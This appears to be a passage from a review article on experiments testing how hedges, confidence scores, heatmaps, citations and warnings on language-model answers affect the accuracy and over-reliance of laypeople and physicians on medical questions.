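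First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy). Participants who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, at 74.2%. The AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people ignore it would have raised their accuracy. The result shows that people take first-person hedges into account, but not that hedging would help users of a more accurate system.

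An exploratory analysis reports participants' accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, hedges never used | 88.5% | 33.0% |
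| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI gave wrong answers without hedges, participants were about half as accurate as people who answered the same questions with no AI. Hedging recovered only part of that loss. People in the first-person group also seem to have become more careful with answers that had no hedge.

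These figures give a rough idea of when a hedge is worth adding. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong, so it helps overall if more than 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. The threshold is 43% for an impersonal hedge, which turned people away from more right answers. Among GPT-4o's MedQA answers, 34% of those with low token probability were wrong, compared with 21% of those with low stated confidence. By this estimate, first-person hedges would help if a developer added them to answers with low token probability, but would do slight harm if the developer added them to answers with low stated confidence. People might react differently to a system that is usually right, though, so a developer would have to test this.

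Hedges also affected how people used the system. Participants shown first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a hedge and 23% of those without one. Impersonal hedges added about 24 seconds per question. People who saw first-person hedges rated their intention to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. A company that judges its product by how often people return could therefore remove first-person hedges, even though they helped users most.

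Small changes in wording may matter too. In a test on trivia questions, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be.

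### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbots don't display the model's internal confidence, so readers have to judge it from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about that confidence readers lose this way. The 301 participants in this non-clinical study were US adults, and the questions came from MMLU and a trivia collection.

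Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token-based confidence, which participants did not see. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

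The models' confidence scores helped identify wrong answers, but readers received almost none of this information. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the answers were right.

Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot errors. The mean AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". A chatbot that explains a wrong diagnosis at length may therefore be more convincing than one that only names it.

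The researchers then had the models write explanations with low, medium or high expressed confidence. To simulate a chatbot whose wording reflects its confidence, they kept only the ratings for which the two matched. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Readers who suspect an error can correct it only if they know the right answer or where to find it. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. They were right on 33% of those questions, while the model was right on 39%.

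A doctor is more likely than a patient to know enough to replace a doubtful answer. A patient who reads a clearly worded statement of uncertainty about a drug interaction may also need a pharmacist's phone number.

### Percentages, diagrams and highlighted words

A developer can also display confidence next to the text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three such displays in an experiment with 192 people who had degrees but no medical jobs. As in Kim and colleagues' study, participants answered eight medical questions and the AI was right on half of them. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of these displays:

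- a bar showing a single percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument
- a heatmap that coloured each word by its token probability

The table shows the main results of both experiments. Each row compares a group that saw a display with the group in the same experiment that saw AI answers without it.

| Display | Study | Agreement with the AI | Participants' accuracy |
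|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | Kim and colleagues | 80.9% → 74.8% | 63.9% → 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedge | Kim and colleagues | 80.9% → 77.6% | 63.9% → 67.9% |
| Single percentage | Villavicencio and colleagues | 67.4% → 65.7% | 65.7% → 61.7% |
| Percentage per step | Villavicencio and colleagues | 67.4% → 66.9% | 65.7% → 64.6% |
| Coloured words | Villavicencio and colleagues | 67.4% → 73.0% | 65.7% → 64.8% |

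None of the three displays improved accuracy. The heatmap made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. People clicked the links in an answer 32% of the time with the step-by-step diagram, compared with 56% without it. They also searched the web less when they had the diagram. Some people apparently treated the diagram, which was meant to show doubt, as a substitute for checking. One participant explained that the AI tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

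The single percentage gave the most discouraging result. Participants agreed with 77% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones when they saw it, compared with 83% and 52% when they didn't. They therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with the percentage, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Random hedges raised accuracy, but showing the model's real confidence did not. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores are one reason. A bar that shows little uncertainty beside a wrong answer reassures the reader, whereas "I'm not sure" is an obvious warning. The experiment also can't separate the effect of each display from that of the signal behind it, because the heatmap used token probabilities and the other two displays used stated confidence. Token probabilities reflect doubt about wording as well as facts, which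 may be why some participants found the heatmap unhelpful.

### Physicians and cited evidence

Doctors can still misjudge a signal, although they know more than the people in these experiments. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that uses Llama 4 Scout to answer from retrieved guidelines and textbook passages, which it cites. The physicians rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. They saw no confidence score, so the study provides indirect evidence about how physicians use such scores.

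Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The most useful cases are the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

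| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | 121 | 50 |
| Physician adopted the right answer | 93 (77%) | 17 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right | 23 | 25 |
| Physician gave up the right answer | 15 (65%) | 2 (8%) |

Apparent citation support was only weak evidence that CORA was right. In these disagreements, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer and 67% of the time when none did, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Physicians gave apparent support much more weight than that justified, deferring to CORA in 75% of the disagreements with it and only 25% of those without.

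This interpretation assumes that the citations influenced the physicians. But physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more willing to call a citation supportive. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary citation support experimentally and that the physician was right and CORA wrong in only 48 decisions. They expect confidence scores to work similarly, as cues that can replace checking instead of prompting it.

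Physicians also wrongly rejected CORA's advice more often than they wrongly followed it. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA had offered the right one, and switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. A display designed only to make physicians more sceptical of a system like this could therefore lower their accuracy.

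Agreement with the AI can be reassuring too. German general-practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said they felt less uncertain when a language model confirmed their assessment, and some recognised that this could be a false sense of security. Chanda and colleagues' figures suggest such reassurance is usually justified. When a physician and CORA gave the same first answer, it was right at least 91% of the time. But in the 44 decisions where both were wrong at first, no physician ended with the right answer.

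#### Other evidence from clinicians

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a higher rate of over-reliance than of distrust of correct outputs. Physicians ranked outputs by how much they would rely on them, and the researchers counted only the top rank as trust. For a tool-using version of OpenAI's o3, over-reliance was 23.9% (49 cases) and distrust was 4.6% (5 cases). These percentages are hard to apply to practice because physicians had to rank one output first even when all of them were poor.

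Trials of ordinary language-model assistance have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning and a later one with a modest improvement in patient care tasks. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), recent reviews find that assisted clinicians do better on average on several diagnostic measures, but the studies differ widely and have a substantial risk of bias.

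Assistance can also take time. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a language model spent 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 for the control group. A busy clinic would therefore need more than three and a half extra minutes per case. The students' confidence rose from 5.2 before using the model to 7.0 afterwards. They were also much more accurate, listing the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions in 91.2% of cases against 47.1%, so the extra confidence had some basis.

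Studies of other kinds of AI point to the same risk, but they tested different signals. *AI Consilium* cites a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Chanda and colleagues also cite work on imaging AI in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses. A heatmap on an X-ray shows where a classifier found its evidence, not how likely a language model's answer is to be right.

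The experiments described here all measured answers to written questions or cases, not patients' health, so they can't show whether displaying uncertainty prevents harm, delays treatment or sends more people to hospital unnecessarily.

### Confidence scores in answers to patients

Patients increasingly read their radiology reports online, and a chatbot could explain the reports and rate its confidence in its explanations. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested whether those ratings would be worth showing to patients, though no patients took part. The researchers generated 2,000 questions about 200 real reports and collected 12,000 answers from GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades.

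A patient would learn almost nothing about whether an answer was adequate from a high confidence score given by GPT-4o mini, Grok or Claude. GPT-4o mini gave inadequate answers 16.1% of the time both overall and when its confidence was 8 or more, so a high score had a likelihood ratio of 1.0. The ratios for Grok and Claude were about 1.02 and 1.05. The correlation between confidence and accuracy reported earlier was similarly poor (0.124 at most).

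Of the 146 answers with the most serious errors, 129 (88.4%) had a confidence of 8 or more. (The abstract gives 131 serious errors, which doesn't match the counts for the three models.) This pattern varied by model. Claude scored only about 3% of its answers below 8, but these included 10 of its 26 serious errors. A low score from Claude was therefore a strong warning, although a high score meant little. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 26 errors, but a hospital could use such a score to send the rare low-confidence answers to a radiologist without showing patients the score.

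The models were least accurate on questions about diagnostic confidence, where 82.3% of their answers were accurate, compared with 98.1% for questions about terminology. GPT-4o mini answered only 62.3% of the diagnostic confidence questions accurately. A patient who asks how certain a finding is may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks what a term means.

Stated confidence was almost as uninformative in a forecasting task. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted which patients would develop a dangerous loss of blood flow after a brain haemorrhage. Its mean confidence was 74.0 to 74.6 for right predictions and 73.0 to 73.1 for wrong ones. A doctor would have no reason to treat a prediction with a confidence of 74 differently from one with a confidence of 73. Predictions with a confidence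 of at least 75 were right more often than the rest, but about a quarter of them were wrong.

### Answer sets, silence and general warnings

If a system gives a set of possible answers, the reader doesn't have to interpret a percentage. When it replies that a man with painful urination has either chlamydia or gonorrhoea, his doctor can order a test for both. "70% confident in chlamydia" doesn't name the alternative that the doctor needs to exclude. The experiments above did not show readers such sets, so they can't establish whether doctors would examine every option or choose the first.

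A model can also withhold its answer, and the group in Kim and colleagues' study that saw no AI answers gives a rough idea of the effect. Compared with people who saw a first-person hedge, this group was 12.7 points more accurate on questions the AI got wrong and 11.3 points less accurate on questions it got right. People would therefore be more accurate with no answer than with a hedged one only if the answer had at least a 47% chance of being wrong. Even among GPT-4o's answers with low token probability, only 34% were wrong. But the group without AI answers searched the internet for 93% of the questions. Patients who get "I don't know" from a chatbot may not search as hard, and some can't judge what they find.

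Deployed chatbots mostly use a simpler display. Villavicencio and colleagues describe how the major platforms warn users that the systems can make mistakes and that they should check the answers. A warning that appears with every answer has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it doesn't help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones, though it may encourage checking in general.
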